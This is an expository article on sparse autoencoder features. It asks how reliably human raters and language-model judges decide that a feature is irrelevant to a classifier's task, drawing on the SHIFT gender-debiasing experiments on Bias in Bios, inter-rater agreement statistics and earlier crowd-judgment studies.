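# How reliably people and language models judge that a dictionary feature is irrelevant to a task

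## What does it mean to judge a feature irrelevant to a task?

A text classifier built on a language model learns to sort documents from labelled examples, and it can learn to rely on a cue that its designers didn't intend. For example, a classifier that assigns professions to biographies may use the gender of the person described, because gender and profession are correlated in the training data. One way to repair such a classifier is to break the language model's internal activity into many small components and delete the ones that carry the unintended cue. This works only if the judge, which may be a researcher, a group of raters or a second language model, can identify those components. Judging a component *task-irrelevant* means deciding that it encodes an unintended cue and should be deleted.

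### Features, and what ablation does to them

A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, its activation, which changes from layer to layer. Single entries in that list seldom mean anything a person can name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

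x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the activation, each vᵢ is a direction of unit length, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction on the current token, b is a constant offset, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the dictionary fails to reproduce. A *feature*, or latent, is one direction together with its strength on each token. Training minimises the gap between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the total strength that drives most strengths to zero. Training uses no labels and doesn't name the directions, so any meaning given to a feature is an interpretation someone makes afterwards.

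The dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, have 64 times as many directions as an activation has entries. The error term still accounts for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in x. Some of the information about gender could therefore be in the error term, and a judge who read every feature would miss it.

Ablating a feature means switching it off. Zero-ablation sets its strength to zero, so that x becomes x − fᵢ(x)vᵢ, while mean-ablation replaces the strength with a fixed average. If a feature has strength 3 on the word "she" and strength 0 on "hospital", zero-ablation subtracts three units of its direction from the first activation and leaves the second unchanged. The later layers then run on what remains (*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, 2026). The error term usually stays in place. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager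 and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, adds it back after the edit in its ablation tests so that only the chosen features change.

This method is coarse. It removes a feature from every token of every text, whatever the feature was contributing there, so the judge has to give one verdict for all of its uses.

### SHIFT on a set of biographies

SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) made judging a feature irrelevant to a task a practical matter. Marks and colleagues demonstrated it on the dataset Bias in Bios, which holds over 400,000 online biographies from 28 occupations, according to *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024). That paper infers each subject's gender from pronouns because nobody had asked the subjects for it. The dataset's original paper, *Bias in Bios* (2019), tried deleting pronouns, first names and titles to remove gender information.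 Proxies such as the word "mother" remain, which is one reason to look for gender inside the model as well as in the text.

Marks and colleagues drew two sets from this material. The *ambiguous set* contains only male professors and female nurses. The *balanced set* contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. To train the classifier, they averaged Pythia-70M's activations over each biography in the ambiguous set and fitted a linear probe (a weighted sum with a threshold) to the averages. SHIFT then takes four steps.

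1. Find the features that drive the classifier. The measure is the classifier's error on the correct label, −log C(y|x), and a feature's effect is the change in that measure when its strength goes to zero. Running the classifier once for every feature would be slow, so the method estimates the effects from gradients and keeps the features above a threshold. Here 67 remained.
2. Have a human inspect each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task, in this case telling professions apart.
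3. Ablate the features that the human judged irrelevant, which in this first experiment were 55 of the 67.
4. Optionally, retrain on the same ambiguous set, to win back performance that the ablation disrupted.

Every step in this list except the second could run without a person. The second step cannot run on the ambiguous set alone, because every professor in that set is a man and every nurse is a woman, which makes the profession and gender labels identical. Any statistic that relates a feature to profession, such as a correlation, a difference in means or an estimated effect on the classifier, therefore has the same value when calculated for gender, however large the sample.

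In machine learning, the wider problem is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training pipeline as underspecified when many distinct models perform equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. In an example from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), a classifier can learn to recognise a disease by the drains fitted to patients already under treatment, and then do worse on the untreated patients it was meant for. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that separating features that are causally related to a label from those that merely accompany it requires information from outside the dataset.

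Labels can supply that information. *Diversify and Disambiguate* trains several classifiers that disagree with one another, then uses a few labelled examples from the target population to pick one. The balanced set would serve the same purpose here, because a classifier can be right about either the gender or the profession of male nurses and female professors, but not both. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) notes that a classifier's accuracy on profession and its accuracy on gender can therefore average at most 75 per cent. The paper trained probes on biographies of professors and nurses in which gender and profession were perfectly correlated. The probe on Pythia-70M scored 77 per cent on gender and 72 on profession, while the probe on the larger Gemma-2-2B scored 64 and 86. Both averages were close to the limit, but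 which cue the probe favoured depended on the language model.

SHIFT is for designers who have no balanced dataset or don't know in advance what the unintended cue is. It replaces the missing labels with a judgement about which features are irrelevant to the task. Other methods presented as unsupervised also rely on judgement. For example, *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) recovers candidate directions from the change in a model's weights, but still advises practitioners to inspect them and make a "domain-informed judgment" about removal.

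### Three questions inside one verdict

A judge who calls a feature irrelevant is answering three questions, and can get any one of them wrong while getting the other two right.

One concerns response: on which tokens, and in which texts, does the feature fire? A judge answers it by reading.

Another question is whether deleting the feature changes the classifier's output, and in which direction. A judge cannot answer this by reading. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that how a feature varies with a behaviour does not in general determine the effect of deleting it. In an example they chose after the fact, ablating the top-ranked feature for a prompt about the language of Turkey barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025)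 reports a similar split between features whose inputs look relevant to a concept and features that change the text a model writes.

The remaining question is whether the classifier may use this information for this task. No experiment on the network can answer it, because the answer depends on what the designers want. Marks and colleagues say explicitly that unintended signals are a problem because they are unintended, not because they predict badly. The Gemma-2-2B experiment shows how much the judgment depends on the designers' intent. The probe there had mostly picked up profession, so Karvonen and colleagues declared gender the desired concept and profession the unwanted one, and ablated the profession features. A feature that fires on nursing vocabulary is therefore irrelevant in that experiment, but the same feature would be relevant if the probe were meant to classify profession.

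A hypothetical feature fires on the word "she", but only in biographies of nurses, and pushes the classifier towards "nurse". Two careful judges see the same examples, write the same description of the feature and accept the same measurement of what ablating it does, but they disagree about whether it is irrelevant. One removes it, arguing that the task is to tell professions apart by the work people do, and that the feature gives a female nurse a push that a male nurse with identical duties does not get. The other keeps it, arguing that it carries information about nursing, which the classifier is meant to identify, and that it does not fire in biographies of female professors, so it never pushes them towards the wrong label.

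Neither has misread anything. More examples would not make them agree, but a more precise task description might. If the task requires treating two people who do the same work the same way, she is right. If the only goal is to get as many labels correct as possible, he has a reasonable argument. Deciding when a correlated attribute legitimately belongs to a task would take a separate, longer discussion.

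Once the brief is fixed, a judge can make two kinds of error. A *wrongful removal* is the ablation of a feature that the task legitimately needs. A *missed cue* is a feature that the judge keeps even though it encodes the unintended cue. Assessing a judge requires counting both, because a judge can avoid every missed cue by removing all the features, or every wrongful removal by keeping them all. SHIFT's last step, retraining, can restore some of the accuracy lost to a wrongful removal if other features carry the same information. It gives no protection against a missed cue, because it uses the ambiguous set, where a gender feature that the judge kept still predicts the label perfectly.

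Many features are easier to judge than the invented one. Marks and colleagues removed a feature that fires on female-related words in biographies of women and raises the probability of words like "husband" and "née", but kept one that fires on "RN" and "nurse". In their captions, they use the word "probably" when explaining both decisions.

### What the judge has to go on

People and language models usually judge a feature from its *top-activating examples*, the passages on which it fires most strongly, with the responsible tokens marked. They also get a short list of *promoted tokens*, the words whose probability the feature raises most. Marks and colleagues used passages from The Pile, a large public collection of text, and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated the feature. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues used a language model as the judge and gave it less to work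 from. It received the top five passages from 10,000 random samples of web text, five promoted tokens and four worked examples of how to score. It scored the feature's relation to each concept on a list, using a scale from 0 to 4.

This evidence fits the three questions unevenly. The passages bear on response, though they come from general text and a feature may behave differently in biographies. Promoted tokens look like evidence about role, but they concern the language model's prediction of the next word, and the biography classifier never predicts a next word; it feeds the averaged activations to a linear probe. What does concern the classifier is an *attribution score*, an estimate of how much a feature contributes to its output. For a probe that sits directly on the SAE's output, Karvonen and colleagues compute it as

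I = (d · P)(a₊ − a₋)

where d is the feature's direction, P holds the probe's weights, and a₊ and a₋ are the feature's average strengths on texts with and without the concept. A feature scores high if it points the way the probe is looking and also fires more on one class than on the other. Procedures mostly use such scores to choose which features go before the judge, and the judge may never see them. On the ambiguous set they could not help with permission in any case, since the difference between nurses and professors is also the difference between women and men.

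The model judge's instructions don't mention permission. The judge scores how strongly a feature's behaviour is related to a concept, and the researchers set a rule for which features to delete based on those scores. In the version closest to SHIFT, the rule is to ablate high-attribution features that the judge scores as unrelated to the desired concept. The invented "she" feature relates to both nursing and gender, so this rule would keep it. A rule that removed everything related to gender would delete it, even though the judge's scores would be the same.

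Some later work selects features without a judge. Karvonen and colleagues, in *SAEBench*, choose features by their attribution to a probe trained on the unwanted label, citing the cost and possible bias of a model judge. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) selects them in the same way. This method requires labels for the unintended cue, which SHIFT was designed to work without. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores on the benchmark based on this method fell as the SAEs received more training when 500 features were ablated, and he advises against using it to evaluate SAEs. His audit covers the method's use in comparing dictionaries and does not measure how well it picks features for a particular classifier.

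Few studies directly measure judgments that a feature is irrelevant, and most of the available evidence concerns response, or what makes a feature fire. In the standard automated test of interpretability, as *SAEBench* implements it, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict which of 14 passages will make it fire. Even a perfect score would provide no evidence about role or permission. Some studies do test role. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), two people judged whether passages written under a feature's influence showed its supposed effect, and they agreed on 93 per cent of the passages. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), graduate students matched descriptions to the text that features produce.

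The closest comparison to SHIFT's keep-or-remove decision may be in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026). A language model and a panel of three psychologists reviewed the same 723 candidate features and marked the valid ones. The model kept 286 and the psychologists 138, with 103 in common, so the panel rejected nearly two thirds of the model's choices. However, they were judging whether each feature was valid, not whether it was irrelevant to a classifier's task.

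## What did the first human-judged experiment show?

Marks and colleagues judged 67 features but had no correct answers to check each judgment against, so they tested the judgments together. They ablated the 55 features they had judged irrelevant, ran the edited classifier on the balanced set, and checked whether it still sorted people by gender. It mostly did not. This is good evidence that they found the gender features that mattered most, but weaker evidence about how well people make such judgments in general, because these judges knew which cue to look for and the cue was easy to recognise.

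### What the judges removed and kept

Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves. In their preprint, they describe using Pile passages and ablation effects. The conference version instead names Neuronpedia, a website that shows a feature's top-activating passages and its direct effect on the model's output. The Pythia-70M verdicts and accuracies are the same in both versions, so there was probably only one round of judging.

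Most of the 67 candidate features were simple, and many just detect gendered pronouns or names, such as "he" or women's first names. A few respond to professions, including one for "RN" and "nurse" and one for passages about science and academia. The judges kept 12 of the 67 features.

The conference version adds a second model, Gemma-2-2B, where the judges rejected 43 of 46 features. Before judging, the researchers set aside features that fire mainly on the marker at the start of every text. These features can have a large effect on the model's output, but their promoted tokens are almost no help in interpreting them. Features that nobody could interpret were not ablated and so stayed in the classifier, which avoids removing relevant features by mistake but risks leaving in irrelevant ones.

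### The accuracies

Marks and colleagues report these percentage accuracies on the balanced set. The gender columns show how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
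| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle (trained on balanced data) | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

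A little algebra makes the table easier to read. Let A be the average accuracy on male professors and female nurses, for whom the gender cue gives the right answer, and let C be the average accuracy on female professors and male nurses, for whom it gives the wrong one. The four groups are equal in size, so profession accuracy P and gender accuracy G are

P = (A + C) / 2 and G = (A + 100 − C) / 2

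and therefore A − C = 2(G − 50). Each point of gender accuracy above 50 is a gap of two points between the people the cue helps and the people it hurts.

The original Pythia classifier got 99.3 per cent of the first kind right and 24.5 per cent of the second. SHIFT changed these figures to 92.5 and 84.5 per cent, and retraining then raised them to 95.1 and 91.1. The gap between the two kinds fell from about 75 percentage points to 8, and then to 4.

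The result after retraining is the best evidence of whether the judges missed gender cues. The classifier was retrained on the ambiguous set, so it could have relied on any strong gender feature they had overlooked. But its gender accuracy stayed at 52.0 on Pythia and 52.4 on Gemma, so the judges can't have missed much that was both present in the dictionary and easy to use.

Wrongful removals are harder to detect. On Gemma, profession accuracy was 76.0 after ablation and rose to 95.0 after retraining, the same as the oracle. The remaining activations carried enough information to replace anything useful the judges had deleted, so you can't tell from the retrained classifier alone whether a judge was careful or removed several profession features by mistake.

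The concept bottleneck also relies on human judgement, but the researchers judged which words were relevant instead of inspecting features to find irrelevant ones. They chose 20 words, such as "nurse", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", reduced each biography to 20 numbers measuring its similarity to those words, and trained a classifier on the numbers alone. On Gemma, this classifier did better than SHIFT without retraining, but on Pythia it did worse. Retrained SHIFT did better than the bottleneck on both models, and is the fairer comparison because the bottleneck classifier is also trained on its restricted inputs.

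### Why the skyline is not an upper bound

The feature skyline uses labels instead of human judgment to choose which features to ablate. It ranks the same candidate features by how much they contribute to gender accuracy on the balanced set, then ablates as many as the humans did. Marks and colleagues compare SHIFT with this skyline and conclude that the human selection was optimal or nearly optimal. On Pythia, the human selection had a worst-group accuracy of 76.0%, compared with 62.9% for the skyline.

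The skyline can be exceeded on worst-group accuracy because it ranks features by their effect on gender accuracy instead. The ranking doesn't measure how much a feature helps to recognise professions, so the skyline will delete a feature that carries information about both gender and profession if its gender effect is large enough. A human who sees that the feature fires on "RN" can keep it. The ranking also scores features separately, although the ablation removes them all at once, so two features that duplicate each other may each look unimportant until both are gone. Finally, gender accuracy is an average over the whole set, whereas worst-group accuracy depends on a single group.

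On Pythia, the two selections have the same profession accuracy, but the skyline's mistakes are more concentrated in one group.

Such an imbalance need not come from gender. On Gemma, SHIFT without retraining lowered gender accuracy to 51.5, but its worst-group accuracy was only 50.0. By the equations above, female professors and male nurses averaged 74.5, so if one of these groups scored 50.0, the other scored about 99. A classifier that gets nearly everyone right in one profession and about half in the other probably has its threshold in the wrong place. Removing 43 features shifts every biography's total score but leaves the threshold unchanged. Retraining resets the threshold, and worst-group accuracy rises to 92.9. Worst-group accuracy before retraining is therefore a poor measure of how well the judges did, and the table has no retrained skyline for comparison.

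The skyline's 62.9 also doesn't fit the other figures in its row. A profession accuracy of 88.5 and a gender accuracy of 54.3 imply an average accuracy of 84.2 for female professors and male nurses. Even if one of those groups scored 100, the other would score 68.4, and the same reasoning gives a higher minimum for the remaining two groups. The 62.9 may come from a different run or sample, or it may be an error. If the skyline's correct figure were 68.4, the human selection would still be ahead, but by less than the table shows.

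This comparison has a more basic limit, because even a bad judge who removed the same number of features would have removed mostly the same ones. Any two choices of 55 features out of 67 must share at least 43, and on Gemma, any two choices of 43 out of 46 must share at least 40.

The random control doesn't solve this. Ablating random features changed almost nothing. Those features presumably came from the whole dictionary, because a random 55 of the 67 candidates would include about 45 of the ones the humans rejected, and it would be very surprising if ablating those did so little. If they did come from the whole dictionary, the control shows that finding the influential features matters, but it is weak evidence about the judging that follows. A more useful control would ablate a random 55 of the 67, or all 67. The table also lacks a baseline for rejecting every candidate without reading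 any, which would have matched the researchers' judgments on 82 per cent of the Pythia features and 93 per cent of the Gemma features.

### When the judges could not judge

Marks and colleagues also tried to run SHIFT on neurons, the individual entries of an activation, instead of dictionary features, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. One neuron fired at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly on any token in a sentence that contained capital letters or numbers. They could not tell whether it contributed more to gender or to profession. Another responded positively to tokens starting with a capital letter and negatively to many other tokens, in which they found no common theme.

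Better judges would not have made the method work with neurons. The neuron skyline, which used the balanced labels to select neurons, reached only 75.5 per cent accuracy on profession with Pythia. With Gemma, its accuracy on the worst group was 5.6 per cent, lower than the unedited classifier's. The neurons most involved in predicting gender were also useful for predicting profession, so a single verdict on a neuron could not be right for both uses. Crowd raters in the same paper also found the dictionary features much easier to interpret than neurons.

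The failure is partly to the judges' credit, because they admitted that they couldn't tell, and did so before looking at any accuracy that depended on the answer. For the 67 dictionary features, however, the paper reports only two outcomes, relevant and irrelevant, and no measure of how sure the judges were.

### What the design leaves out

The experiment doesn't test Marks and colleagues' claim that SHIFT works even when nobody knows the cue in advance. The people who judged the features had also built the ambiguous set and chosen gender as its cue. A feature that fires on "she" immediately looks irrelevant to someone expecting a gender cue. Someone who knew only that the classifier should tell nurses from professors might have taken longer to judge it irrelevant, or might have kept it.

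The paper also reports no second rater for the 67 verdicts, so agreement can't be calculated. According to its limitations section, feature labels may vary across annotators and with the task. An outside judge could have chosen a different 55 features to remove and reached much the same accuracy, or kept one important pronoun feature and reached a much lower one. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because it contains only one set of verdicts per model.

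Many layers of Gemma-2-2B gave equally accurate classifiers on the ambiguous set, and the researchers used the balanced set to pick the layer whose classifier generalised worst. They disclosed this choice, which they made to leave the most room for improvement. It makes the original classifier look worse than a typical one would, but it didn't help the judges assess individual features.

### Was the task too easy?

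Critics argued in 2025 that the biographies are too simple to validate SHIFT, citing experiments on Pythia-70M. Ten of the 55 rejected features belong to the dictionary for the embedding layer, which looks up a fixed vector for each token before the model uses any context. Ablating only these ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3 per cent. Ablating all 55 had given 88.5 and 76.0. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84 and 58.5.

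Without using any features, the critics then deleted pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a probe on the model's first layer. Its accuracy was 93.7 per cent overall and 89.2 per cent in the worst group, about as good as SHIFT with retraining. The probe generalised well even though the deleted categories did not include first names or words like "mother". With the same deletion, a probe on layer 4, the layer used in the original experiment, reached only 86.5 per cent.

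Much of the measured success therefore came from the features that were easiest to judge. An embedding feature responds to a token in the same way wherever it appears, so context cannot change what the feature means. If its top-activating examples all mark the word "she", the judge only has to recognise a pronoun and remember that gender is the unwanted cue.

The later features can be harder to judge. A judge has to read whole passages to see what the "husband" and "née" feature responds to, for instance. Removing the other 45 features after the ten embedding features raised profession accuracy by 2.9 points overall and 3.7 in the worst group. This small gain doesn't show that the 45 verdicts were wrong or useless, because ablating those features alone also repaired most of the damage. The two groups overlap in what they remove, since later features draw on the embeddings. But with so little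 left to gain, several mistakes among the 45 could have gone unnoticed.

The critics objected to the dataset and did not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. They wanted tests on distinctions that a word list can't capture, such as whether a model that scores answers gives higher scores for correctness or for flattery.

One of SHIFT's inventors has accepted much of this. He wrote that the success of simple word deletion showed that the task was easier than expected, and made him less confident that SHIFT would work on more complicated correlations. He was also unsure that interpreting features helps people discover spurious correlations. He saw SHIFT's achievement as removing a known cue without labelled data that isolates it, and he knew of only one other technique, the concept bottleneck, that could work under the same conditions. A participant in the same discussion doubted that this situation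 would arise often, since people willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could collect the missing data instead.

The reply is convincing about the purpose of SHIFT, but it also implies that SHIFT has an advantage over word deletion only when no one can list the words that carry the cue. If someone knows the cue and can list those words, word deletion needs no gender labels either. This limit is what matters most for judging, because when no list exists, the judge has to recognise the features without one. The biographies provide almost no evidence about that case.

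### A repetition in 2026

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the task with a cheaper way of finding candidate features. They average each feature's strength over a biography, which gives a list of numbers z, and choose weights w that minimise

prediction loss(y, w · z) + λ‖w‖₁

where y is the profession label and the second term pushes most weights towards zero. The features with the largest remaining weights become the candidates. People then pick out the gender features by hand, set them to zero, and feed the rest straight into the classifier.

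After retraining, accuracy on profession was 94.2 per cent with Pythia-70M, and 88.7 per cent in the worst group. The corresponding figures were 95.1 and 92.9 per cent with Gemma-2-2B, and 96.9 and 91.5 per cent with the larger Gemma-2-9B. Hand-picking gender features therefore worked again, with different candidates and on a bigger model. But the dataset and the cue were the same, so the criticism about word-level features applies here too.

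Yin and colleagues describe two ways to work out what a feature encodes. They collect the tokens that activate it across many sentences, and change a word in one sentence to see whether the activation disappears. For example, one feature has an activation of 1.35 on "himself" in "He said that himself was hungry", which drops to zero when "himself" is replaced with "him" or "he". The feature also activates on "itself" and "myself", so they label it "-self". A judge who had seen only "himself" could easily have thought the feature encoded male gender and removed it.

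This does check what makes a feature fire, but not whether the classifier should use the feature. The worked examples come from GPT-2 small on a grammar task, not from the gender features removed in the biography experiment, and the paper reports no second rater for those gender features.

The feature counts are also hard to reconcile with the original. For SHIFT on Pythia-70M, Yin and colleagues give the same accuracies as Marks and colleagues but list 49 selected features, where the original had 67 candidates and removed 55. On Gemma-2-2B they list 65 features for SHIFT, against 46 candidates in the original, and report slightly different accuracies, which suggests a new run. Profession accuracy after retraining was 94.2 in their version and 95.0 in the original. If the runs used different features, the choice had little effect on final accuracy. The main time saving they report, 36.5 seconds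 against 257.6 for SHIFT on Pythia-70M, excludes the time people spent interpreting the features.

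## How often do people agree about a feature?

Neither Marks and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues report a second rater, so evidence on agreement must come from older studies in which several people judged the same features. These studies concern other kinds of network, and they mostly publish only the majority verdict, not the individual votes. Still, they come closest to the decision that SHIFT requires.

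### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of features on which two raters give the same verdict. This measure is misleading when most verdicts go the same way. Suppose two people judge the 67 candidate features from the biography experiment, and each marks 55 as irrelevant.

| | Second rater: irrelevant | Second rater: keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: irrelevant | 47 | 8 | 55 |
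| First rater: keep | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 55 | 12 | 67 |

They agree on 51 of the 67 features, or 76 per cent. But two people who each picked 55 features at random, without reading anything, would agree nearly as often. The chance that both reject a given feature is (55/67)², or 0.674, and the chance that both keep it is (12/67)², or 0.032, which makes 0.706 in total. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

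κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.761 − 0.706) / (1 − 0.706) ≈ 0.19

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. For these two raters, it is about 0.2. Each wanted to keep 12 features, but they chose only four of the same ones, and random picking would give about two. If each had rejected half of the features, the same 76 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.52.

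The Gemma-2-2B experiment, where the judges rejected 43 of 46 features, is even more lopsided. If two people each rejected 43 features and none of the three they kept were the same, they would still agree on 40 of the 46. Their raw agreement would be 87 per cent, but their kappa would be −0.07.

Kappa is also weak here because it depends on very few features. If the two hypothetical raters had agreed on eight features to keep instead of four, kappa would have been 0.59. The original kappa of 0.19 has a standard error of roughly 0.18, so one pair of raters judging one set of 67 features could hardly distinguish poor agreement from moderate agreement. It is better to publish the whole table than kappa alone.

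Kappa also measures only consistency, so two people who make all the same mistakes score 1. It counts every feature equally, even though a disagreement over a strong pronoun feature could change the classifier far more than a disagreement over a weak one.

### What the crowd ratings measured

Marks and colleagues asked outside raters how interpretable features were, rather than whether they were irrelevant to a task. Raters saw each feature's top-activating examples and the tokens most affected by ablating it, wrote a description, and then scored the feature's interpretability from 0 to 100 and its semantic complexity.

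Features from the biography classifier averaged 81.5 for interpretability, and a set of features that the model uses to match verbs to their subjects averaged 62.3. Dictionary features chosen at random averaged 52.8, and neurons from the biography task averaged 36.0.

The 81.5 average covers only 30 of the 67 features that the researchers had to judge, the ones with the largest estimated effects. The average for the other 37 may be lower.

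The researchers recruited the raters from the Slack channel of ARENA, a community of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and acknowledge that a random sample of people would probably have varied more. They publish group averages without the number of raters or the spread of scores, so readers can't tell how much the raters agreed. An average of 81.5 could mean that everyone gave about 80, or that some gave 100 and others 60.

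Raters often labelled a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked syntax, such as the feature firing on plural nouns. This habit matters more for SHIFT than any of the averages. A rater who makes this mistake may still give the feature a high interpretability score, because the passages seem to have a theme. A high score therefore means that the rater sees a pattern, which may be the wrong one. The score also doesn't show whether the classifier should use the information.

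Raters can disagree about what a feature represents and still agree that it is irrelevant to the task. One rater might describe a feature as "women's first names" and another as "female characters in stories", which are different claims about when it fires, and both might remove it from the biography classifier. Raters can also agree on a description but disagree about relevance, as the two judges of the invented "she" feature did. Agreement that a feature is interpretable, or even on what it represents, therefore doesn't show that raters agree it is irrelevant.

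### Ten workers and a word cloud

Four years before SHIFT, *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, decide which features of a text classifier to disable. The classifiers were small convolutional networks with 30 features each, and every feature responded to phrases of two, three or four words. Workers saw each feature as a word cloud of the phrases that activated it, with the phrases that activated it most strongly in the largest type.

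The workers judged what a feature meant, not whether to remove it. For a classifier that separates surgeons from nurses, they chose whether the cloud was relevant to surgeons, to nurses, or possibly to either. Ten workers answered each question, and the researchers disabled a feature if the majority's choice differed from the class that the feature's weights in the network supported.

In a first test, the researchers checked whether such pooled judgments match how useful a feature is. They trained classifiers on only 500 restaurant reviews, so that some features would be poor, and ranked the features by their average score from ten workers. Disabling the ten best-rated features lowered the classifier's macro F1 (an accuracy-like score averaged over the classes) from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the ten worst-rated raised it to 0.743. On product reviews, disabling the ten worst-rated features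 lowered the score from 0.829 to 0.821, so the workers had given some useful features low ratings.

The same procedure did not work with a recurrent network. Disabling the ten best-rated features on restaurant reviews lowered the score from 0.799 to 0.798, which was less than the loss from disabling the ten worst-rated. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that their word clouds described these features inaccurately, and also found a lot of redundant information in the network. Either would make human ratings look uninformative. If the first explanation is right, ten people can all read a display correctly and still misjudge the feature it describes.

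The next experiment is the most similar to SHIFT, because it uses biographies of surgeons and nurses from the Bias in Bios dataset and gender is again the unintended cue. The researchers firmly instructed workers not to treat gendered terms as a sign of either profession. They ran the same experiment on a classifier that detects abusive posts but tends to flag harmless texts about women.

They measured bias by adding up how far the classifier's false positive rates for texts about men and for texts about women each differed from its overall false positive rate. They did the same for false negatives. Both sums would be zero for a classifier that made each kind of mistake at the same rate for texts about men and texts about women.

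| Who chose the features | Biographies: false positive gap | Biographies: false negative gap | Biographies: macro F1 | Abuse: false positive gap | Abuse: false negative gap | Abuse: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original classifier) | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Majority of ten workers | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| One annotator, stricter rule | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

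On the biographies, the workers' choices reduced both gaps substantially. But most workers judged phrases like "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students" relevant to the profession, so those features stayed in. They are real examples of the problem illustrated by the invented "she" feature.

The researchers then asked one annotator to review all the clouds again and disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gendered word, whatever else they contained. This reduced the gaps further while barely lowering macro F1. The annotator disabled an average of 12 features per classifier, compared with the crowd's 11.33, so the improvement came mostly from choosing different features rather than removing more.

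On abusive language, the crowd's choices widened both gaps. Many features again mixed the two kinds of content, as in "these girls are terrible", and the workers kept them. The stricter rule removed 18 of the 30 features, while the crowd removed 12. It narrowed both gaps to below their original values, but macro F1 fell by four points.

More workers would probably not have helped in either case. The workers reasonably answered the question on the screen, which was whether the phrases had to do with nursing or with abuse. The annotator answered a different question, and that changed the outcome. The comparison wasn't fair, because the researchers wrote the annotator's stricter rule after seeing which features the crowd had missed. Still, the result suggests that the wording of the instructions can matter more than the number of judges.

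Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues report the majority decisions but give no measure of how much the ten workers agreed. Votes of ten to zero and six to four lead to the same decision. The mixed features seem the most likely to have split the vote.

### Core or spurious in photographs

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) is a larger study of the same kind of decision, using images. Singla and Feizi took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and selected the five features that contributed most to each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a feature. For each pair, Mechanical Turk workers saw the five images that activated the feature most, heat maps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to activate it more. They also saw a definition of the class and three ordinary photographs of it.

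Five workers judged each pair. They said whether the feature focused on the main object, another object or the background. They also gave a reason and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A feature counted as spurious if most workers chose another object or the background. Of the 1,160, 160 were spurious and 1,000 were core, meaning part of the object itself. For space bars, miniskirts and seatbelts, all five features were spurious.

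The paper reports that 205 workers completed an average of 5.66 tasks each, or 1,160 answers in total. Five answers per feature would make 5,800, so the reported average is presumably five times too low. Workers earned ten cents a task and about eight dollars an hour, which implies that a typical answer took about 45 seconds.

The verdicts are lopsided here too, but in the opposite direction to SHIFT's. If every worker called 14 per cent of features spurious at random, two workers would still agree 76 per cent of the time. Singla and Feizi publish the majority verdicts and two easy examples on which all five workers agreed, the legs of a barn spider and the feathers of a ruffed grouse. They have also released the anonymised answers, so anyone could calculate how often the workers agreed on harder cases.

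A majority verdict from five workers can also be much more consistent than one worker's judgement. If each worker independently has an 80 per cent chance of calling a certain feature spurious, two workers would give the same answer 68 per cent of the time, but two separate panels of five would reach the same majority verdict 89 per cent of the time. A reliable crowd verdict therefore doesn't guarantee that one researcher working alone, as in SHIFT, would be as reliable.

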